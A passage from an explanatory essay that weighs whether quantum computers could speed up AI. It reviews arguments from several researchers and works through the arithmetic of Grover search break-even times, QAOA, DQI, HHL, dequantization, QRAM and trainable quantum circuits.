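Among faster algorithms, Grabowska and Gunia look most closely at those for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Several studies found quadratic speed-ups in how such programs make decisions. But how well a program learns depends on how often it interacts with its environment, and faster decisions do not speed up the environment. This is a serious limit for a robot, but less so for a program that learns from games or mathematical exercises, where the environment is also software, although a quantum computer would then have to speed up that software too.

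Their broader claim is that accelerating existing, specialised AI systems would bring only limited progress towards superintelligence, because those systems lack general reasoning. They wrote this in 2023 and 2024, and later progress in AI has weakened the claim. In September 2025, Aaronson described (quoted in Willison, 2025) how GPT-5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, helped him with a proof in quantum complexity theory after several wrong attempts, though he thought it almost certainly couldn't write the whole paper. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, a later talk to students at MIT, he described AI as excelling at writing code and solving competition mathematics. By July 2026, commenters under Aaronson's *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* were discussing an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials that had occupied many mathematicians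 for years. One noted that the counterexample was easy to check by hand.

It is hard to say how much of this came from compute alone, because developers also changed their data, network designs and training methods. But most of the networks' computation is still matrix multiplication, and developers have repeatedly found that larger versions of a design, trained on more data, do better across many tasks. We can no longer safely assume that a known method will have roughly the same abilities when run at a much larger scale. Grabowska and Gunia could still reply that none of these systems is a superintelligence.

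AI's past gains from extra compute give only limited support to the view that quantum computers will add much to AI. Those gains came from chips that perform enormous numbers of ordinary multiplications on ordinary data. A quantum processor doesn't add to that capacity, and it helps only where someone has a quantum algorithm for part of the work.

### Speed without new ideas

Sevilla and Moreno accept that quantum computers may speed up AI, and they ask what kind of help that would be. They write about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and briefly apply their argument to AI capabilities.

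Sevilla and Moreno divide research into stages in which researchers state a problem precisely, solve it in theory, find a slow working solution, and finally find a practical one. Computer chess took this path from Claude Shannon's paper of 1950 to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. Quantum computing helps with the later stages. Shor's algorithm, for instance, solved a problem that mathematicians had stated long before. Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which quantum computing had helped researchers work out what the problem was, and they thought alignment was stuck at that point, with no agreed statement of the whole problem.

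People who hold this view treat a quantum computer as a "black box accelerator". It may create a compute overhang, meaning that developers suddenly have enough computing power to run methods that used to be too slow. Proponents of this view don't expect it to create a comparable supply of new ideas.

By the same reasoning, Sevilla and Moreno say that researchers who design an AI's incentives can mostly ignore quantum computing. What a system tries to achieve doesn't depend on which chips it runs on, so researchers can study a classical equivalent. The obvious objection is that the classical equivalent might be exponentially slower, and a system that is safe when slow might be dangerous when fast. They reply that a design isn't really safe if its safety depends on the system not getting exponentially more compute. That is a demanding standard, and in practice developers also rely on testing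 what particular systems can do. A sudden speed-up could make those test results out of date.

Sevilla and Moreno have a worry of their own about extra compute. With enough of it, a developer could search through huge numbers of designs and keep whichever scored best, without working out from first principles what ought to work. The winning design might do its job without anyone understanding how. Training already does something similar, since it finds weights that no person chose. A large enough increase in classical compute would raise the same worry, so it isn't specific to quantum hardware. It also depends on the speed-up being large, which gives people who expect only modest speed-ups less reason to share it. (Sevilla and Moreno treat the separate question of whether people could monitor a running quantum AI as a possible exception to their conclusion.)

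The best reply is that compute and ideas are hard to separate. Babbush and colleagues, like Zhao, think that some quantum methods might show their value only in large-scale tests, as neural networks did. Huang and colleagues go further and prove that nobody could predict certain quantum advantages using classical resources alone. Today's list of useful quantum algorithms is therefore a poor guide to the eventual list, though the algorithms added later may have nothing to do with AI.

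Sevilla and Moreno also leave open the possibility that quantum computers could help AI indirectly. Quantum computers might help scientists find better materials, which might lead to better classical chips for running AI.

### Classical AI as a rival in chemistry

Simulating molecules and materials is the application of quantum computers that nearly everyone in the field expects to work. Classical AI has already been very successful at a related problem, predicting how proteins fold, and it might succeed in other parts of chemistry before quantum computers do.

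The Quantum Frontiers essay *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* discusses FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms in the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Chemists still don't understand how its electrons are arranged. According to the essay, there may be no fundamental barrier to a classical AI that predicts properties like this, and the main obstacle may be a lack of training data.

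Complexity theory gives some support to this, because it defines a problem's hardness by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger, and a single molecule has a fixed size. When a family of materials differs in only a few adjustable quantities, its properties often change smoothly with them, so a model can learn from some cases and predict the others. A quantum computer might then be needed only to produce the training data. Babbush and colleagues also think this is conceivable for FeMoco and for the Hubbard model, a simplified picture of electrons moving through a solid.

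Producing the data could also be slow. By one estimate, a calculation for FeMoco would take nine hours on a machine with about five million physical qubits. At that rate, 100,000 equally difficult molecules would keep one machine busy for about a century. A useful set might be much smaller, because chemists already use a few very accurate calculations to improve many others that need less computing.

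Classical methods that don't use AI also keep improving. Babbush and colleagues write that IBM and D-Wave each claimed in 2024 to have calculated a physical quantity beyond classical reach, and that several groups soon challenged both claims using fairly standard methods. Researchers also challenged a 2025 claim by the company Quantinuum by simulating its results classically. In July 2026, however, Aaronson wrote that quantum computers now apparently give the best available estimates of some properties of the two-dimensional Hubbard model.

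A commenter under that post, who signs as Vladimir and describes himself as a former computational condensed matter physicist, made a sharper case against commercial value in chemistry. A chemist looking for a better catalyst for making fertiliser can rank the candidates with a classical approximation, perhaps combined with machine learning, and test the best ones in the laboratory. More exact energies help only if they change the ranking. Laboratory tests would settle the close calls anyway, so the extra accuracy matters most when the classical method ranks a good catalyst too low to be tested.

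He also pointed out that to find a molecule's lowest energy, a quantum computer needs a starting state that already resembles the right one, and chemists usually get that from a classical approximation. So the quantum method may work best where the classical answer was already close.

Aaronson replied that the chemists he trusts range from cautiously excited to very excited. They care about reaction rates as well as lowest energies, and they expect they can improve on a reasonable first guess. FeMoco gives this reply some support. Babbush and colleagues report that researchers know how to prepare a very good starting state for it, but that no classical method has reached the accuracy chemists need. Vladimir agreed that a large, error-corrected machine would almost certainly produce new science, and doubted only that major commercial uses were close.

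Even an excellent simulation may not remove an industry's main obstacle. Babbush and colleagues note that finding candidate molecules is not the main bottleneck in drug discovery. Researchers still need expensive clinical trials, in which most candidates fail, to learn whether a candidate works and whether it is toxic in the human body.

### Problems that a trained model could not take over

A quantum computer would be permanently useful for some problems, such as factoring, because solved examples would barely help a classical AI solve new ones. Babbush and colleagues look for such problems, which have exponentially many hard cases and no pattern that a classical model could learn from a manageable number of solved ones. They also require a better-than-quadratic speed-up on typical cases.

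They know of only fifteen. More than half come from number theory or related algebra. A few resemble data analysis, such as finding communities in a network or detecting a hidden pattern in a large array of noisy numbers (tensor principal component analysis). They list the real-world application of the latter as "unknown". Only one of the fifteen is a physics simulation, the Willow measurement of how a disturbance spreads through random circuits.

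*Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* describes what a natural example would look like. A physical system would have many independent settings and a measurable signal that depends on them. A quantum computer could calculate the signal efficiently and another could confirm the result, but a classical computer could not calculate it efficiently for typical settings, even with training data. An AI would then need a quantum computer for every prediction. The essay treats the random circuits as the first demonstration of such a signal on a quantum device. It is not known whether, or how often, nature produces these signals outside the laboratory. If they turn out to be common, Spiropulu and Neven's case becomes much stronger.

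### Where the two views part

Despite their different conclusions, both sides accept Shor's algorithm, expect quantum computers to simulate some physics better than classical machines, and admit that nobody has yet shown a practical benefit for mainstream AI. Babbush and Neven are on opposite sides, although Babbush works in the laboratory that Neven leads, and he and his co-authors thank Neven for discussing their paper with them.

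Researchers disagree about how large a speed-up must be to matter. Spiropulu and Neven count quadratic gains in optimisation as a broad benefit for AI. Babbush and colleagues think that a practical advantage in the next two decades will probably require more than a quadratic speed-up. If so, most of those gains would not arrive while AI is changing fastest. In his talk at MIT, Aaronson called the known speed-ups for optimisation and machine learning "either modest or specialized or speculative".

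They also differ over data. If future AI improves mainly by learning from text, images, code and its own attempts at problems, quantum computers will help only if there is a quantum method that works on ordinary data, and Spiropulu and Neven's evidence for such methods is mostly theoretical. If it improves by learning from molecules, materials and quantum sensors, a quantum computer could supply something that no classical machine can. Even then, someone could argue that the result is better chemistry rather than a more intelligent AI.

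Another question is which technology will mature first. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) estimates that current machines can run thousands of two-qubit gates per computation, and that wide scientific and commercial use will require billions or trillions. Aaronson told the MIT students that the remaining engineering might take a few years, or a decade or more. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that no company will run AI at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. Its analyst adds that quantum computing will most likely not be ready for any commercial AI work this decade, and that no peer-reviewed result shows a quantum advantage on such work. This outlook is compatible with Spiropulu and Neven's date of around mid-century. It is hard to reconcile with Kop's forecast, which points to a date between 2028 and 2030, if he meant systems in wide commercial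 use.

Classical AI is raising the standard that quantum computers have to beat, but it may also help find uses for them. Babbush and colleagues found that AI is not yet broadly capable of the creative leaps that new quantum algorithms require, but they report early success with an internal Google tool, based on Gemini, that looks for practical problems where known quantum speed-ups could apply. If very advanced AI arrives before large error-corrected quantum computers, quantum computing will have had little part in creating it, though that AI may then find uses for quantum computers.

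## How much faster search, optimisation and matrix calculations could run

Arithmetic settles much of the disagreement over quadratic speed-ups between Spiropulu and Neven on one side and the sceptics on the other. With a quadratic speed-up, a quantum computer takes fewer steps, but each step is far slower than on an ordinary chip, so it finishes sooner only on problems large enough for the steps saved to make up for the slower speed. An exponential speed-up does this at much smaller problem sizes. The exponential speed-ups proposed for AI are in matrix calculations, and they depend on conditions that real training runs may not meet.

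### Grover's algorithm

Lov Grover's search algorithm of 1996 is for problems where a program can check a candidate answer but nothing hints at where to look. If there are N candidates and one solution, a classical computer has to check about N/2 of them on average. Grover's algorithm works as follows:

1. Hadamard gates give all N candidates the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. The computer runs the checking program on the whole superposition and flips the sign of the solution's amplitude. This is one query to the oracle. The programmer only needs to know how to recognise a solution, not which candidate it is.
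3. A fixed set of gates replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes. The solution's amplitude is now negative, far below the average, so it ends up far above it.
4. The computer repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and then measures.

With eight candidates, the amplitudes change like this:

| Rounds | Amplitude of the solution | Amplitude of each other candidate | Chance of measuring the solution |
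| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |

The third round makes the right answer less likely, so the computer has to stop at the right time. The quantum state can be pictured as an arrow that starts at a small angle θ from the wrong answers, where sin θ = 1/√N. Each round turns the arrow by 2θ towards the solution, which lies at a right angle (π/2) to the wrong answers. For large N, θ is about 1/√N, so the search needs about (π/4)√N rounds. For the 1,048,576 strings that twenty qubits can represent, that is 804 queries instead of about 524,000. If M of the candidates are solutions, the number falls to about (π/4)√(N/M).

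Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can search fundamentally faster than Grover's algorithm if it can only check candidates. Better hardware therefore can't turn Grover's quadratic speed-up into an exponential one.

The largest searches on error-corrected qubits so far are tiny. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports a search of eight entries, two of them solutions, on three logical qubits. A perfect machine would always find a solution to this search in one round.

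Grover's algorithm suits problems in which a short program generates and checks the candidates, such as guessing an encryption key. Popular accounts often describe it as searching a database, which is misleading for a stored list because every query has to reach all N entries in superposition.

### The break-even time

Let tc be the time a classical computer takes to check one candidate, and tq the time for one round of Grover's algorithm. The two searches take:

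- classical: (N/2) × tc
- quantum: (π/4) × √N × tq

These are equal when √N = (π/2) × tq/tc. Putting this value back into the quantum time gives the break-even time:

T = (π²/8) × tq²/tc

On any problem that the quantum computer finishes sooner than this, the classical computer would have finished first.

If tq is 10 milliseconds and tc is 1 nanosecond (about three clock cycles of an ordinary processor), the break-even time is about 123,000 seconds, or 34 hours, for a search of about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ candidates. This assumes the quantum computer is competing with a single chip. Search is easy to divide among chips, and using 10,000 of them cuts the effective tc by a factor of 10,000, which raises the break-even time to about 39 years.

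Adding quantum computers helps less. If 10,000 of them each search an equal share of the candidates, the search gets √10,000 = 100 times faster. A buyer would need as many quantum computers as the rival has chips just to bring the break-even time back to 34 hours. Faster gates help more, because the break-even time depends on the square of tq, so gates that are ten times faster cut it by a factor of 100.

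### Published estimates

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Google's quantum laboratory. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean, Neven and colleagues (2020) counted Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1 and which quantum programs use for ordinary logic. They estimated that an error-corrected Toffoli gate on superconducting qubits would take about 170 microseconds, so a query that needed only 100 of them would take 17 milliseconds. They assumed a classical core would do the same work in 33 nanoseconds. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would have to run for 2.4 hours to break even with one core and for about a year to break even with 3,000. They chose 3,000 because error correction would probably occupy thousands of classical processors anyway.

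Their more realistic example was simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a candidate solution and gradually stops accepting changes that make it worse. The problem had 512 variables, and each pair scored better either when its two values matched or when they differed. A quantum step took 440 milliseconds and a classical step 7 nanoseconds. The table gives the break-even times for a quadratic speed-up, and what they would be if the speed-up were cubic or quartic. With a cubic speed-up, M quantum steps replace M³ classical ones, and with a quartic speed-up, M⁴.

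| Speed-up | Against one core | Against 1,000-fold parallel computing | Against million-fold parallel computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this problem. The other two show how quickly the difficulty disappears with a larger speed-up.

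In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023), Hoefler, Häner and Troyer made assumptions more generous to quantum computers. They compared an imagined machine with 10,000 logical qubits and logical gates that take 10 microseconds with one classical chip that had as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020. For the quantum computer to finish before the classical chip, and within about two weeks, each query could contain at most 68 yes-or-no logic operations with a quadratic speed-up, or a fifth of a single 16-bit multiplication. With a quartic speed-up, the limit was 2.8 million multiplications. The quadratic limit rises if the classical work can't be split up, but only to a few thousand multiplications per query even in the worst case for the classical chip, which they call extremely unrealistic.

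Bitcoin mining is a useful test of quantum search because miners already spend about 15 gigawatts on brute-force search. They scramble data repeatedly until the result falls below a target. At the January 2025 difficulty, a miner needs about 2⁷⁹ tries on average, while Grover's algorithm would need about 6 × 10¹¹ rounds. But a new block arrives about every ten minutes, so a quantum miner would have to split the search across a huge number of machines. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) estimates that this would take about 10²³ physical qubits and 10²⁵ watts, a few per cent of the Sun's output. BTQ Technologies funded the work. The exact figures depend on uncertain assumptions about power per qubit, but the estimate is so far above miners' current power use that this uncertainty doesn't matter.

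### What might change the estimates

*Quantum-Accelerated Self-Consistent Field* (2026) still cites the view that error correction will probably cancel out quadratic speedups on modest quantum computers. Two other 2026 papers show how that could change.

One way is to speed up the gates. Standard error correction repeats each logical measurement, and the number of repetitions grows with the code's distance, a measure of how many errors it can withstand. *Lifted surgery* (2026) describes practical ways to remove this repetition for a family of newer codes. Babbush and colleagues assumed a distance of about 30, so if nothing else slowed the machine, gates might become up to 30 times faster and break-even times up to 900 times shorter. The 880 years in the annealing example could fall to about one year.

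The other way is to find a larger speed-up. Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, studied the same kind of problem, with every variable connected to every other. The task was to draw random samples that favour better solutions. Earlier quantum methods took the random changes of a classical algorithm and sped up the search quadratically. The new method generates the changes by simulating a quantum system, which lets the search jump to distant candidates that are still good. Incudini and Mazzola estimate that the number of classical steps grows as the sixth power of the number of quantum steps, and that the break-even time falls from about 1,000 years to less than a day.

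That would overturn the usual pessimism, at least for this problem, but the evidence is thin. The exact calculations cover only systems of up to ten variables, and the results for fifty and beyond are extrapolations. The figure of less than a day assumes physical operations of 20 nanoseconds and gate errors lower than current machines achieve. The classical algorithm used for comparison is also weak. Its step count grows about 10¹⁴-fold between the smallest systems and fifty variables, roughly as fast as the number of possible candidates, so it does little better than listing every candidate. The classical timings leave out some stronger techniques, such as parallel tempering, which runs many linked searches at different levels of randomness.

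The number of operations a machine can perform also matters. The 34-hour search above takes about 12 million rounds, or about 700 million Toffoli gates if each round uses about 60. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) describes a possible 2028 machine that could perform about 10 million logical operations. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) lists optimisation among the tasks that need between a billion and a trillion. For comparison, *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) finds that quantum computers become faster than classical ones at simulating quantum dynamics when the system has only a few tens of sites.

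Watrous also expects the speed of classical chips to cancel out Grover's advantage for any search people could run soon, but warns against assuming that it always will. The break-even formula supports both points. For Grover's algorithm to be faster in those searches, tq would have to fall far below 10 milliseconds, though nothing in physics fixes it at that value.

### Why nobody would search for a neural network's weights

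Even a quantum computer would take far too long to replace training with a search of every possible setting of a network's weights. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion possible settings, which Grover's algorithm would need about 2 to the power of 800 billion queries to search. A network with only twenty such weights would need about 2¹⁶⁰ queries, which would take more than 10³¹ years at a billion queries per second.

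Many different settings of a network work well, and a quantum search needs to find only one of them, but they can still be a tiny fraction of all possible settings. Suppose a random network has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right. About 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks would get them all right, and a quantum search would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ queries to find one. Real training data contain far more than 1,000 answers.

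Classical training avoids the problem by using gradient descent instead of blind search. Each backward run through the network shows which way to adjust all 100 billion weights to reduce the error. If each update uses ten million tokens, a training run on ten trillion tokens takes a million updates. Blind search would still be far slower than this with a quadratic speed-up, so the speed-up is useless for training.

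Gradient descent is also an obstacle to what Gabor and colleagues call the "Holy Grail", performing all the rounds of training in superposition. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the rounds depend on each other and a computer cannot try them side by side.

Grover's algorithm might instead search among a trained model's possible answers. Developers already improve results by having a model write many attempts at a problem and keeping one that passes a check. In principle, a quantum computer could find one good answer among 10,000 with about 80 queries, but it would have to run the model as part of every query. A model with 100 billion weights needs 100 billion multiplications per token, and the machine that Hoefler and colleagues imagined performs about 10,500 per second, so it would take about 110 days to produce one token.

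### Optimisation

Many practical problems have more structure than blind search, and quantum algorithms may be able to use it. Klusch and colleagues describe a standard form for such problems, in which each variable is 0 or 1 and each pair of variables adds a given amount to a total that the solver tries to minimise. Programmers can rewrite a very wide range of hard problems this way, including scheduling and routing, though this doesn't make them any easier to solve. That range partly explains why companies advertise so many uses for quantum optimisers.

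Quantum annealers are special-purpose machines that try to find the best answer to a problem by slowly changing a physical system. In theory, a slow enough change always ends at the best answer, but real annealers don't guarantee it. How slow the change must be depends on the smallest energy gap between the system's lowest-energy state and the next one during the change. The method is efficient only if that gap doesn't shrink too fast as the problem grows.

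The Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm (QAOA) runs on general-purpose quantum computers. It starts with all candidates in superposition and alternates between two operations. One rotates each candidate's amplitude by an angle that depends on its score. The other mixes the amplitudes of candidates that differ in one bit, so that they interfere. A classical computer can tune the strength of each operation so that good candidates become more likely to be measured.

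In 2025, Farhi, Gutmann, Ranard and Villalonga studied QAOA on MaxCut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. For networks in which every point has three links and there are no short loops, they calculated classically that QAOA would get more links between the groups than any classical algorithm was known to guarantee. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence of a potential quantum advantage. However, a guarantee covers the worst case, and classical programs that offer no guarantee often find better splits in practice. The networks studied are also unusual, since real ones tend to be full of short loops.

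Decoded Quantum Interferometry (DQI), which Jordan, Shutty, Wootters and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a stronger result. It uses interference to turn an optimisation problem into one of correcting errors in a garbled message, a problem engineers have studied for decades. Its best case is optimal polynomial intersection, the task of finding a polynomial that passes through an allowed value at as many points as possible.

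Suppose half of all values are allowed at each point, and the polynomial has a tenth as many adjustable coefficients as there are points. A random polynomial takes an allowed value at half the points. The best-known classical approach chooses the coefficients so that the polynomial takes allowed values at a tenth of the points, and gets half of the rest by luck, for a total of 55 per cent. DQI reaches about 72 per cent. No known classical algorithm does as well in a reasonable time, though nobody has proved that this is impossible.

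The advantage is less clear for problems without this algebraic structure. The DQI paper includes a problem about satisfying as many simple equations as possible, where DQI beat simulated annealing but lost to a classical program written for that problem. In 2025 Ojas Parekh showed that wherever DQI gives a worthwhile guarantee on MaxCut, a classical computer can find the exact answer efficiently.

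Some quantum optimisation algorithms appear to offer more than a quadratic speed-up, but on problems that AI developers rarely need to solve. Training a network isn't one of these problems, because developers want weights that work well on new data, and the lowest possible error on the training data doesn't ensure that. Planning and scheduling are closer to the problems these algorithms solve, and an AI system could send such tasks to a quantum computer if a practical advantage appeared.

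### Solving equations with the HHL algorithm

Most proposals for faster machine learning on quantum computers go back to a 2009 algorithm by Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, known as HHL. It solves systems of linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers, b a list of known results and x the list of unknowns. Fitting a straight line to data is one such problem.

The matrix A stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. HHL first stores b as the amplitudes of a quantum state. It splits this state into parts along the directions that A stretches without turning, finds the stretch factor λ for each part, and multiplies the part's amplitude by a number proportional to 1/λ. This last step sometimes fails, and the computer then has to try again. When it succeeds, the amplitudes of the resulting state are proportional to x.

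For example, suppose A leaves one direction unchanged and halves another, and b has amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8 in those directions. Undoing A gives 0.6 and 1.6. The squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1, so these are scaled down to about 0.35 and 0.94. A measurement finds the second direction 88 per cent of the time, but doesn't reveal the amplitudes themselves.

The number of steps the HHL quantum algorithm needs to solve N linear equations can grow as slowly as log N, while a classical computer that writes out all N unknowns needs at least N steps. For a trillion equations, log₂ N is about 40. Huang and colleagues consider this a genuine quantum advantage, because a fast classical method for everything HHL can do would imply that quantum computers are no more powerful than classical ones.

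In a 2015 essay, Aaronson set out four conditions that a user has to meet to get this speed-up:

1. **Loading the input.** The computer must be able to prepare b as a quantum state quickly. If b is an arbitrary list of N numbers, just reading it takes N steps.
2. **Access to the matrix.** The computer must be able to apply A efficiently. This usually means that each row has only a few non-zero entries, and that a fast procedure can find them.
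3. **Conditioning.** The largest stretch factor must not be too many times larger than the smallest. This ratio, the condition number, multiplies the running time, so if it grows in proportion to N, the exponential speed-up is gone.
4. **Reading the output.** The user must be satisfied with a summary of x, such as an average or a comparison with another list. Reading all N numbers takes at least about N runs.

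Some problems in physics and engineering may meet all four. The equations for a vibrating structure or a wave in a solid follow a regular rule, so the computer can calculate the matrix entries as it needs them, and an engineer may want only one number from the solution. Spiropulu and Neven mention such uses. Customer data and internet text follow no such rule, so the computer has to load them. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that the speed-up disappears if the matrix comes from stored data or the user needs the full solution.

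### Dequantization

Even when a quantum computer meets these conditions, the comparison with classical methods can be unfair. The best-known example is recommendation systems, where a shop uses a huge, incomplete table of customers and products to suggest a product that a given customer will like. In 2016 Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm for this whose running time grew only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size. It appeared to be exponentially faster than any classical method.

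In 2018 Ewin Tang, an undergraduate supervised by Scott Aaronson, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match a quantum algorithm for making recommendations, but instead found one that did. The quantum algorithm assumed that the data were already stored in a form that made quantum states easy to prepare. Tang noticed that the same storage lets a classical computer pick entries at random, with large entries more likely to be picked than small ones. Sampling this way allowed the classical algorithm to make good recommendations after reading only a tiny part of the data.

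A simpler case shows why this works. Suppose a computer needs the inner product of two lists x and y, which is the sum of the products xᵢ × yᵢ, and the squares of each list's entries add up to 1. A quantum computer can estimate it from two quantum states. A classical computer can estimate it by repeatedly picking a position i with probability xᵢ² and averaging the values of yᵢ/xᵢ. Over many picks, this average approaches the sum of xᵢ² × yᵢ/xᵢ, which is the inner product. After 10,000 picks, the typical error is at most about 0.01, however long the lists are.

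Researchers call this dequantization, and it soon spread to other algorithms. Tang also found a classical algorithm that matches the quantum method for dimensionality reduction, given the same kind of access to the data. Spiropulu and Neven's table lists an exponential speed-up for that task with data handling as the only caveat, which is too weak for ordinary stored data. The exponential advantage remains when the data arrive as unmeasured quantum states, as in the Sycamore experiments, because a classical computer then has no entries to pick from.

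Dequantization works only when a few underlying patterns, such as a handful of common tastes, explain most of the table. Even then, Tang's running time grows as a high power of the number of patterns, so a quantum computer could still be much faster in practice. Nobody has dequantized HHL for matrices with few nonzero entries per row and many independent patterns. Proposals for training neural networks need such matrices to keep an exponential speed-up.

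### Training wide neural networks

The algorithm behind Spiropulu and Neven's hope for cheaper training comes from a 2021 paper by Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd. It applies to neural networks with extremely wide layers. Each weight in such a network barely changes during training, so the trained network's answer for a new example can be predicted by solving a linear system whose matrix compares every training example with every other.

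Zlokapa and colleagues showed that making the network deep as well as wide brings this matrix close to what HHL needs. Most of its entries become small enough to ignore, and the condition number stays manageable. The number of steps in the quantum part then grows with log n, where n is the number of training examples. They stated that an exponential speed-up from start to finish also requires data that are easy to load and results that are easy to read. Using classical calculations, they found that a standard set of handwritten digits met these requirements.

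This setting has limited value for modern AI for two reasons. First, when weights barely move, a network keeps roughly the internal features it started with, whereas language and image models owe much of their ability to learning new ones. Second, if most entries of the matrix are negligible, a classical computer can ignore them too, so it would need close to n steps rather than the n² needed for the full matrix.

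In their *Daedalus* essay, Spiropulu and Neven use this result to compare classical and quantum training in general. They assume that a network has about as many weights as training examples, n, and that training goes through the data t times. Classical training then takes about t × n² steps, and the quantum method takes about n + t × log n. If n is a trillion and t is 1, the classical method needs about 10²⁴ steps and the quantum method about 10¹².

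This gap is large enough to outweigh the slowness of quantum gates. Ten thousand A100 processors would take about six days to do 10²⁴ multiplications. The quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined can load a billion bits per second, so it could load a trillion 16-bit numbers in about four and a half hours. If the formula applied to language models, the quantum computer could be faster. But the proof covers wide networks whose weights barely change during training, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for the networks developers train in practice. The formula also leaves out the condition number and the required precision, both of which multiply the amount of quantum computation needed.

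### What QRAM would have to do

The term t × log n in the comparison depends on QRAM, a memory device that holds the data and can produce a fresh superposition of all n entries in about log n steps, whenever needed. Spiropulu and Neven say that preparing the data takes about n operations, after which developers can use the quantum representation repeatedly to train several models. The quantum state itself can't be reused, because measurement destroys it and the no-cloning theorem rules out copying it first, so the reusable part has to be the QRAM.

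In the usual design, a tree of quantum switches connects the computer to the memory cells. For a trillion entries, the tree is only about 40 levels deep, so a look-up can be fast, but it contains about a trillion switches. A query in superposition passes through all the branches at once, so an error anywhere in the tree can damage the query. Huang and colleagues note that in the best-known error-corrected scheme, the amount of hardware multiplied by the running time grows in proportion to the number of entries. With that scheme, a large memory therefore requires either an enormous machine or slow look-ups.

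An enormous quantum computer would also have to compete with a more powerful classical one. Anyone who could build a trillion error-corrected quantum switches could presumably build a trillion simple classical processors. Those could add up a trillion numbers in about 40 rounds, by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on.

If the computer instead had to reload the data for every use, loading would take too long to be practical. Forty terabytes of text would take almost four days to load at a billion bits per second, so an algorithm that needed a million fresh copies of the state would spend about 10,000 years on loading.

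### Reading out the trained weights

The formula n + t × log n has no term for reading the output. A developer normally wants the trained weights as a file to copy, test and run on ordinary chips. If a quantum computer held a trillion weights as amplitudes, reading them with an overall error of about 1 per cent would take on the order of 10¹⁶ runs. Even if each run took only 40 gates of 10 microseconds each, the reading would take more than 100,000 years.

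The algorithm by Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd avoids the work of reading out a trained network's weights. It only estimates the network's answer for one new example, and each further example needs another run with access to the training data. This might suit a scientist with a few difficult questions, but a chatbot that produces billions of tokens a day would need an enormous number of runs.

In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Liu and colleagues deal with reading more directly. They treat gradient descent as a system of equations describing how the weights change over time, and apply a quantum algorithm for such systems. With T updates and n weights, the effort grows as T² times a power of log n. The network must be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero, and the updates must be small. The system must also be dissipative, so that disturbances die away during training.

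Liu and colleagues used classical computers to test whether real networks, with 7 million to 103 million weights, meet the last condition. They found that a quantum gain was possible early in training, after most of the weights had been removed. They therefore suggest running part of the training on a quantum computer, downloading the remaining weights, and continuing on classical machines. Having far fewer weights to read keeps the download manageable.

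The quantum method's effort grows with T², whereas gradient descent on an ordinary computer takes effort proportional to T, so the quantum method compares less favourably as training gets longer. For a million updates, T² is a trillion, which at 10 microseconds per step would take about four months, before counting the logarithmic factors. The method is still the closest of these proposals to how developers train networks today, but the largest model in the tests was about a thousandth the size of a 100-billion-weight language model, and none of the training ran on a quantum computer.

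Neither proposal includes a practical way to load large amounts of ordinary data. Quantum oracle sketching avoids QRAM, but its proven advantage is in memory use, and it still has to read all the data.

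## Whether quantum computers can learn better from ordinary data

Researchers have tried two main ways for quantum computers to learn from text, images and tables without QRAM. The older way is to train a quantum circuit much as developers train a neural network. The newer one, quantum oracle sketching, reads ordinary data one item at a time. It has far stronger mathematical support, but only for simpler kinds of machine learning than those used in today's AI.

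### Trainable quantum circuits

A trainable quantum circuit contains gates that rotate qubits by adjustable angles, which act like the weights in a neural network. To classify an example, the computer sets other angles from the example's data, runs the circuit many times, and averages a measurement that gives +1 or −1. A classical computer then tunes the adjustable angles to reduce the error. The circuits can be short, so many researchers hoped they would be useful on machines without error correction.

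To adjust an angle, the computer needs the slope, which is how fast the output changes as the angle changes. It runs the circuit many times with the angle a quarter turn larger and many times with the angle a quarter turn smaller, then subtracts the second average output from the first and halves the result. If the output is cos θ, this gives −sin θ, the exact slope. But each angle needs two sets of runs, so a circuit with a million angles needs two million sets for each update. In a neural network, one backward run gives the slopes for all the weights.

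The slopes can also be too small to measure. Suppose n qubits start at 0, each is free to rotate by its own angle, and the computer measures them all, scores each as +1 or −1, and multiplies the scores. The average result is

cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ

and its slope in the first angle is

−sin θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ.

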